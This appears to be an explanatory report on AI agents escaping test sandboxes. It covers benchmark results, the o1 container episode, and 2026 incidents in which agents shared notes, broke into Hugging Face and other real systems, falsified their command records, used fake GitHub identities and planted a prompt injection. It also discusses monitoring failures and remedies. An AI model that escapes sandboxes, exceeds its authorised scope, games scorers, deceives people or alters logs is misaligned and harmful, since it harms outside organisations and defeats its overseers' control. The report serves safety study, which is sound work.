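The formula describes an average over many tasks, and Marchand and colleagues warn that individual tasks needn't follow it. On one task involving excessive permissions, successful runs used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests an agent needed to do a minimum amount of work. Many short attempts would be wasted on that task. On another, where the host's running programs were visible from inside the container, successes came after widely varying amounts of computation, so repeated short attempts could do better than one long one.

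Retrying was a poor substitute for the hint on the hardest tasks Opus 4.5 faced. It failed all five trials on four of the seven level 3 tasks. Its 40% success rate at that level is an average of tasks it nearly always solved and tasks it never solved. If every trial had a 40% chance of success, five trials would produce at least one success 92% of the time. Five trials are too few to show that a task is impossible, because zero successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, using the paper's 95% confidence intervals.

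Willingness also affected the scores. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. However, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of the failures they examined, and nearly half of its runs contained messages that looked like refusals. Its score may therefore understate its ability.

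### The newer models

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, published on 23 March 2026, reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Newer models did better within two months. Marchand and colleagues updated their paper after finding that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates this public benchmark". They gave the newer models 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget, so the improvement reflects more computation as well as better models.

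| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
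| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

The revised figures for the two older models differ slightly from the original figures. The main change is that Opus 4.5 now has two successes at level 5, both on a task where it had earlier found a route the designers didn't intend. All the newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4. Level 4 has only two tasks, and the difficulty ratings are estimates of what is hard for people.

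Claude Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of 90 runs (84%) without being told the weakness. A hint could raise its overall success rate by at most 16 percentage points, compared with about 50 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. For known weaknesses like these, withholding the hint gives less protection as models get better at finding the weaknesses themselves. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the 84% rate is out of date as an estimate of what the best ones can do.

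All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs left the sandbox unusable, typically about a sixth of the way through. Together, the newer models had 75 failed runs that ended this way. In 18 of those, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attempt to exploit the kernel. Such a crash would be hard to miss in a real deployment. An agent that crashes the machine when it fails gets only one attempt, as it does when guessing a kernel's memory layout.

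### Ways out that the designers had missed

Marchand and colleagues intended each task to have one way out. While developing the benchmark, they discovered that models had found four others.

Two of these used default credentials on the virtual machine. One model guessed a well-known default username and password. Another remembered that the software used to create the virtual machines came with a publicly known private key, and where to find it online. That software can replace the default key with a random one for each machine, but the designers had turned this off in their configuration, so the default key still worked. Marchand and colleagues fixed both problems by disabling password logins and replacing the keys.

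The other two involved kernels with more than one known flaw. In one task, a model ignored the intended flaw and used a simpler one. In another, Opus 4.5 checked the kernel version and chose a different known flaw, even though the container already held a working exploit for the intended one.

These designers were security researchers who built a small system specifically to control how an agent could leave it, and they still didn't know all the ways out. AISI concludes that gaps easily appear in container setups even when "security-conscious teams" design them. The missed routes also weaken the case for secrecy, because an operator who doesn't know every weakness can't tell which facts would help an agent escape. The researchers found these routes by reading transcripts of successful runs, which an operator could do only after an escape.

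### The o1 episode of 2024

OpenAI had met the same problem two years earlier, without setting out to test escapes. The September 2024 version of its *o1 system card* explains how o1-preview came to use the exposed control interface mentioned at the start. OpenAI had asked a version of the model that had not yet had safety training to break into a program in another container. A bug kept that container from starting, so the task was impossible as designed.

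The model couldn't connect and suspected a problem with how machines looked up each other's names, so it scanned the network. Through the exposed interface, it found the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy with a changed startup instruction, which made the new container print the flag to its log.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign, ordinary troubleshooting. It also noted that when the original goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources than it had been given, which is an element of what AI safety researchers call power-seeking. Nobody had told the model to escape or that there was anything to find. OpenAI's systems stayed secure because they didn't rely on the container or the virtual machine as a security boundary.

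o1-preview was not a strong hacker. The released version solved none of the university-level challenges in OpenAI's tests. It didn't take much skill to use an exposed control interface, and SandboxEscapeBench places that weakness at level 1. Eight of the nine models in the first round exploited it in every trial.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024 version) reports that the company did not see this kind of shortcut again when it ran its cybersecurity tests on the final o1 model. This is weak evidence that the model changed if OpenAI had also repaired the faulty container and closed the interface.

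### How far the results apply

SandboxEscapeBench measures what agents can do in a sandbox with a known weakness, but not how often real sandboxes have one. Some of the weaknesses it tests would be much harder to find in a well-maintained system. At least two tasks use kernels from 2016, and an operator who installed updates would have fixed those weaknesses years ago. The simpler misconfigurations are more realistic. Marchand and colleagues note that they arise in developers' tools, hastily built tests and early versions of agents.

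No successful run in the first round used a previously unknown flaw, so Marchand and colleagues concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date container software was still adequate for the models of the time. They still advised developers to treat ordinary containers as insufficient by default. The two positions are compatible because an operator may be wrong about whether a container is correctly configured. But the public benchmark deliberately leaves out undisclosed flaws, which became a practical concern with the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

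Monitoring was switched off, so the agents could also scan networks, try passwords and crash the kernel without anyone stopping them. An operator monitoring the sandbox from outside might have stopped some of the successful attempts. But the agents had no search tool or memory of earlier runs, either of which might have raised their scores.

Other benchmarks remove some of these restrictions. *ExploitGym* gives agents vulnerabilities to turn into working attacks and varies the defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of its problems and GPT-5.5 on 120, and models still had some success with widely used defences switched on. *AgentEscapeBench* extends the tests to virtual machines and browser sandboxes. It runs each finished attack on a fresh machine, so the attack can't rely on changes the model made while exploring the original machine.

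Mythos Preview also escaped a sandbox in a test outside these benchmarks. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Anthropic placed the model in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out. The model developed a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, reached the internet and messaged the researcher in charge of the test.

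## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In SandboxEscapeBench, each agent worked alone and began every run with no memory of earlier ones. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI found ways around both limits. They left each other notes, discovered zero-days in software OpenAI had provided, and reached the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. None of them began with the knowledge they needed to do this, and most got it from other agents.

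### What the agents had at the start

OpenAI was running the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, every run had its own container. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its public products, because it wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

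The containers had no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a commercial package service from JFrog, which ran inside OpenAI's network, fetched packages from outside and kept copies. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that installing packages this way was the only network access the test allowed.

An agent therefore started with its task, the tools in its container, a connection to the package service and whatever it had learned in training. Nobody had told it that thousands of other agents were using the same service, what else was on the network, or exactly how OpenAI would score its answer.

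| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8–12 May | During training, an agent that needs an unreachable file tries to get out through the package service and fails. Four days later, another agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, partly with the help of such notes. An OpenAI team notices at around this time. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the run continue. |
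| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the service, which erases the notes. |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume. Agents reach the internet again and begin a new message board. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
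| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. It finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face saw tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and at first didn't know which model was responsible for them.

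### Two investigations

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the events in training in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR states that this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

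On the second visit, METR's transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a set of about 1,300, which covered a little over 90%. Three people couldn't read that many in the time available, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied.

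The two reports differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI's report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", while METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's view, since it describes agents that already had the right flag and kept going because they were worried about the scorer.

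The OpenAI and METR reports also differ on whether the agents altered their own records. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's commands, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made the record show something false. These falsifications were all small tests. OpenAI may have other logs that the agents never touched, but neither report settles the question. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about records that an intruder can reach applies here, because both investigations relied on transcripts to find out what the agents had done.

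### Probing that paid off in training

OpenAI trained the research model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Some of the tasks were broken. OpenAI describes one in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, using an interface that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received the reward. In another task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was also rewarded.

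OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning from one training run and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. This fits the idea that the rewards taught the model to probe, though a more capable model might also probe more because it has become better at it. METR couldn't check, because training was outside its scope.

Training could also have taught the model facts about OpenAI's own systems. A developer can run reinforcement learning on the same infrastructure it later uses to test the model. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. Such a model might retain the information that the package service was a way out, even after OpenAI had erased every note.

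The transcripts suggest that the model remembered a habit more than it remembered the May message board. METR traced the main July board to an agent that found, apparently by experiment, that it could leave text in the service. The agent thought of using this to ask other agents for help only about seven hours later, after deciding that its task was impossible. An agent that remembered the May board would presumably have been quicker. But the habit was enough, because it led agents to examine the one service they could all reach.

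### Why the agents kept looking

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If that is right, models must have produced some of the answers that OpenAI counted as correct without exploiting that flaw.

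The more reasoning effort OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to join the message board. Some agents were allowed far more than OpenAI's public products offer. In SandboxEscapeBench, extra tokens gave an agent more chances to find a planted weakness. In the July incident, they also gave an agent with an impossible task more time to run out of legitimate ideas. An operator can limit both those chances and that time by limiting tokens, but tests like this one allow many tokens so that they can find the upper limit of a model's ability.

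### Notes that outlived the runs

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in.

The board let agents keep information that their own runs didn't retain. The agent that started the board later heard from a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent the newer agent a compressed file of findings. The newer agent noted that it didn't need to inspect one piece of source code because its predecessor had already done so. Containers occasionally reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory but left its messages intact. METR found one agent puzzling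 over notes that it had written but couldn't remember sending.

Agents also learned things they could not have learned from a single run. A run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so an agent could never watch the scorer at work. Some agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped. Agents also learned from each other's failures. One agent announced that it would try to force a reset and never posted again, and the others warned everybody not to repeat the experiment. A lone attacker loses its only attempt if a wrong guess crashes the kernel, but in July a crash ended just one run, and hundreds of other agents learned what to avoid.

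Sharing discoveries can make an escape much more likely. Suppose an escape takes three discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making each of them. An agent working alone has to make all three, so its chance of escaping is one in a billion. With 1,200 agents working alone, the chance that any of them escapes is about one in 830,000. If they share what they find, a different agent can make each discovery. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, so the chance that the group makes all three is 0.7³, or about 34%.

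The numbers are invented, and real discoveries aren't independent of each other. But the difference arises for the same reason as in the byte-by-byte attack of 2014, where the attacker could keep each correct byte while searching for the next.

Agents spread mistakes through the board too. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they told each other that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not check this. METR also describes agents confidently predicting waves of resets that never came.

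### The same service for every run

OpenAI gave each run its own container, but all the containers depended on one package service, and until July many used the same credential to access it. What an attacker learned in one attempt stayed true in the next, as it did with the servers of 2004 and 2014 that restarted unchanged.

The clearest example began on 13 July, when agents stole the key that the package service used to sign administrators' credentials and left a copy in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found the copy and used it to make themselves administrators. These agents hadn't taken part in the theft. The key still worked because OpenAI didn't yet know it had leaked.

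The comparison with restarting servers is inexact, and only some of the differences helped OpenAI. The attackers of 2014 kept their notes on their own machines, but the agents kept most of theirs on OpenAI's, and OpenAI erased them on 6 July without realising how important they were. However, rebuilding the package service was less thorough than giving a server fresh random values. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and withdrew the shared credential, but the new copy ran the same product and still had its other flaws. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and OpenAI had paused the tests for part of that time. Restarting a service also doesn't change a model that has learned to probe it.

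### What secrecy could have changed

Hiding the choice of package service would have done little to stop the agents. They had to use the service, so they would almost certainly have found out what it was, and anyone can study a commercial product. In June, agents got the service to report its own version. On 19 July, other agents read the version of the Linux kernel they were running on, recognised that it had a recently published vulnerability, and exploited it to take over the machine. Updating the kernel would have fixed the vulnerability whether or not the agents could see the version. OpenAI concluded from the incident that advanced models can find new ways into real systems "without source-code access", as Bittau and colleagues had shown for a narrower class of flaws.

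Secret values protected the systems only when people managed them carefully. ExploitGym calculates its flags from a secret value, which OpenAI had left at the default, so within hours agents worked out how to produce any flag. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that agents shared on 10 July had been in a public dataset. When Hugging Face revoked its stolen credentials on 13 July, the agents still running lost their access, and some remarked on it. The signing key at OpenAI was just as easy to replace but remained valid for another six days.

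Not knowing how the scorer worked made the agents more dangerous in one respect. They could have gotten full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Instead, they spent days trying to learn about a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues. If OpenAI had told them how the scorer worked, they would probably have cheated and stopped, which would have ruined the test results but might have prevented the attack. An operator can't count on an agent giving up when it lacks information it wants.

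The best argument for secrecy here is that the agents had to search for local details, which made them easier to detect. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. An agent with a map of the network would have had less reason to run one. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

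OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the sweep may have looked like part of the test. But a signal protects a system only if somebody acts on it. In the arithmetic of guessing, d counted only detections that led to a shutdown, so d was zero for that sweep.

Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents already had administrator access and recovered quickly from the rebuild a week later. But it could still have prompted staff to pool what they knew in time. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, and the on-call staff saw the messages again in June, yet the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't realize the message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered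 an earlier response".

Even when OpenAI did act, it was slower than the agents. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents took over the machine with the outdated kernel and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring software.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests ran and put high-risk agents in virtual machines. It is placing two independent layers of network controls around them, so that a flaw in one service should no longer be enough for an agent to reach the internet. It also stopped using the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. New training tasks reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and for distrusting instructions from other agents.

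Almost none of this depends on keeping the design secret. The exception is a set of decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. These work only if agents can't tell that they are decoys.

OpenAI now also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. After a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at spotting such behaviour. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor wouldn't have needed to be sophisticated to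 detect it.

The largest effect OpenAI reports came from the system prompt and surrounding software it already used in its products. In preliminary experiments, running agents with both could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. This could matter a lot for agents that share what they find. In the invented example above, having 12 agents on the board instead of 1,200 reduces the chance that the group makes all three discoveries from 34% to about one in 600,000.

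These safeguards make agents less willing to use their knowledge, without removing any of it. The transcripts suggest that this could have worked. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". A few refused to take part, but most carried on, often because their task was impossible and other agents were already doing it.

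## Agents that were wrong about where they were: the Anthropic and AISI incidents

OpenAI's agents had to break into a package service to reach the internet. In other tests that became known that summer, agents already had internet access, sometimes without the operator's knowledge. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models used that access to attack real companies and people, often while describing them as parts of an exercise.

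### Anthropic's review of its own tests

After OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

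All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, an outside company that supplies some of Anthropic's tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access but set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The machines did have internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about it until the review. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity filters.

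In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from a fictional company and then found the website of a real company with nearly the same name. It broke in and took credentials and several hundred rows of production data.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering an account took most of the session, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the company's systems.

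In the third incident, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model looked for the flag elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a real company's systems. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

None of these agents needed to know how Irregular had built the environment. Mythos 5 was on the internet by the 30th of its 1,881 actions, and the intrusions relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The runs count as escapes in the broad sense, because the sandbox was meant to be offline, but no agent had to defeat a barrier to get out.

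In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. According to Anthropic, the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

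### Anthropic's second account

Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its evidence was what they had said they believed. The paper also adds a fourth incident, from January, which the first review missed because its search left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

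Mythos 5 had good evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model the output of each command from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It even treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was staged, presumably because its training text ended earlier. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted the evidence in whichever way allowed it to continue.

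Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the website was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic asked it whether it was authorised to use the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it broke into someone else's machine.

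Other developers have reported similar cases. In August, Meta disclosed a problem with an outside company's cybersecurity test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and in September Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite both as evidence that models from more than one developer have attacked real targets.

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore places the fault in the supply of tests rather than in four separate failures by models. That explains the open connection but not what the models did once they were online. An incident at AISI, where nobody had misconfigured the network, suggests that the models' behavior matters at least as much.

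### AISI's test of July 2026

According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at a hacking challenge, using seven models and two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

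The most serious run involved a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target might use. Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. It also planted a prompt injection for any AI coding assistant that might read the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

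iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent correctly decided that GitHub was "genuinely real", although it apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise.

Another Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub credentials in a public place, with instructions for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Like OpenAI's agents, they could pass on what they had learned from one run to the next, but they could do it by leaving notes on the internet, without a shared service inside the operator's network.

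AISI had granted the access and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so this wasn't an escape. AISI knew what its network allowed but didn't expect agents to use the connection against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

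### The October replay

In October UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a longer paper by Järviniemi and colleagues, who tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real.

When an agent's working memory fills up, its software replaces the record so far with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and replaced wording that described real people as "personas". They also added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. The agent continued from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access responded to its commands.

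The extra information didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. Yet with only about four additions, when the researchers paused the task and asked about the maintainer directly, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person.

An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks that 16 facts had failed to stop. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. They find it worrying that the figure wasn't zero, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

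The replay began when the agent had already prepared its attack, so it doesn't show how Mythos 5 would have behaved if it had known these facts from the start. The researchers also ran 100 simulated hacking challenges that named the permitted target at the outset, though the agent began each one with a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of those runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but it usually wrote, correctly, that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

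Anthropic's newer models attempted delivery much less often, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. They also suspected far more often that the challenge was an alignment test, which Mythos 5 raised as a possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations, and the published results support that caution.

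The two organisations agree more closely about Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, calls the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The July account was very different, describing a model that had simply been given wrong information.

### Whether better information would have stopped them

The agents may have done harm because they didn't know where the exercise ended, in which case operators should tell agents more about their environments. Alternatively, accurate knowledge might not have restrained them. Anthropic also replayed its incidents with added information, and its results can be compared with AISI's.

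| Agent and incident | What researchers added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, Python package | Signs that the systems were real | No significant change in actions |
| Mythos 5, Python package | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5, Python package | A reminder of which systems were in scope | 90% stopped if it came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
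| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 100% stopped, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7, real company | A record showing that the company was an established business | 67% acted against the website, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7, real company | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% acted against it, mostly by reading pages |
| Opus 4.7, real company | A note from the operator forbidding access | None acted against it |
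| Mythos 5, GitHub project | 16 pieces of information that the maintainer and the internet were real | 100% continued |
| Mythos 5, GitHub project | The same information and an instruction not to attack | 12% continued |

The research model best supports the first reading, because its behaviour depended on whether it took the target to be real. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, it left the targets alone but went looking for simulated ones, so it might still have mistaken another real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic originally cited this model as the one that stopped on its own. But in replays from the moment it recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

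Opus 4.7 and AISI's Mythos 5 run support the second reading, at least for facts about what is real. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but it decided that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it anyway. Both models mostly stopped when somebody told them that they weren't allowed to continue. An agent has less room to reason as Opus 4.7 did after a direct prohibition than after learning that its target is real.

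Operators probably need to do more than write clearer rules. Anthropic built simulated exercises that stated their scope but could only be solved outside it, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of them. The rate for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was roughly 30%. These results count against Anthropic's suggestion in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have been enough. Mythos 5 also paid less attention to the reminder the further back it was, and an agent may have taken a thousand actions since the opening prompt by the time a rule in it matters.

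Giving an agent permission to stop may be as useful as giving it information. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had wanted to stop but had no working way to do so. Some of AISI's agents, like many of OpenAI's, thought their task had no legitimate solution. Knowing more about the network would not have made any of these agents' tasks possible.

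### When the operator is also mistaken

An operator can only disclose or withhold what it knows. Anthropic told its models about their network, but the information was false. A policy of complete openness would not have changed what it told them, and if it had said nothing, the connection would still have been available to any agent that tried it.

The false statement may have made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat everything they reached as simulated. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had said they had internet access, but its published replays don't test this. The statement was probably not the main cause of the mistake, because AISI's Mythos 5 agent also took real people for parts of the exercise, in a test where internet access was intended. The same mistake occurs outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI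 finding that a model treated the company's real internal work as a simulation in 0.76% of cases.

Operators can find out whether they are wrong about the boundary by testing it from inside. Reading transcripts is a poor substitute, since a random sample of 1,000 from Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. Trying to reach the internet from the agent's own container would have immediately revealed the connection in the Opus 4.7 runs. It might have missed the research model's route through the target machine, so the test has to cover every machine the agent can reach.

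AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and The Record reports that it began scanning about 40,000 past samples for similar behaviour. AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". A network block meets that standard because it works the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is in a simulation.

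Monitoring can fail because of the same mistaken belief about the environment. Anthropic found that its new tools for blocking actions as they happen reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a tool that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Giving that tool the operator's description of the environment would have made things worse, since the operator had also described the environment as having no internet access. AISI's alert was triggered by data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so it didn't depend on what the agent or the operator believed. However, it came three days after the unauthorised activity began.

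## Proposals to keep AI systems and the public from knowing the internals

The agents in these incidents got the knowledge they needed from training text, their surroundings and each other. Years before such agents existed, researchers had proposed withholding such knowledge so that an AI system would know too little to escape. Developers also keep details from the public, since anything they publish can help attackers and may end up in a later model's training text.

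### Confinement with no information going in

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal he called "leakproof". Developers would create advanced AI inside a simulated world where no action could affect anything outside. They would observe its behavior before deciding whether to give it access to the real world.

Chalmers then argued that nobody could achieve this. A system that nobody observes is useless, and observing it already lets information out. The system may also persuade the people watching it to release it, and the more it knows about people, the better it will be at this. Developers would therefore also have to stop information from getting in, by not talking to the system, giving it nothing people had written, and removing any quirks that suggested somebody had designed its world. Chalmers thought that even then, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than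 any person, would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He still recommended confinement for earlier, weaker systems, because even an imperfect version would give people time to study them.

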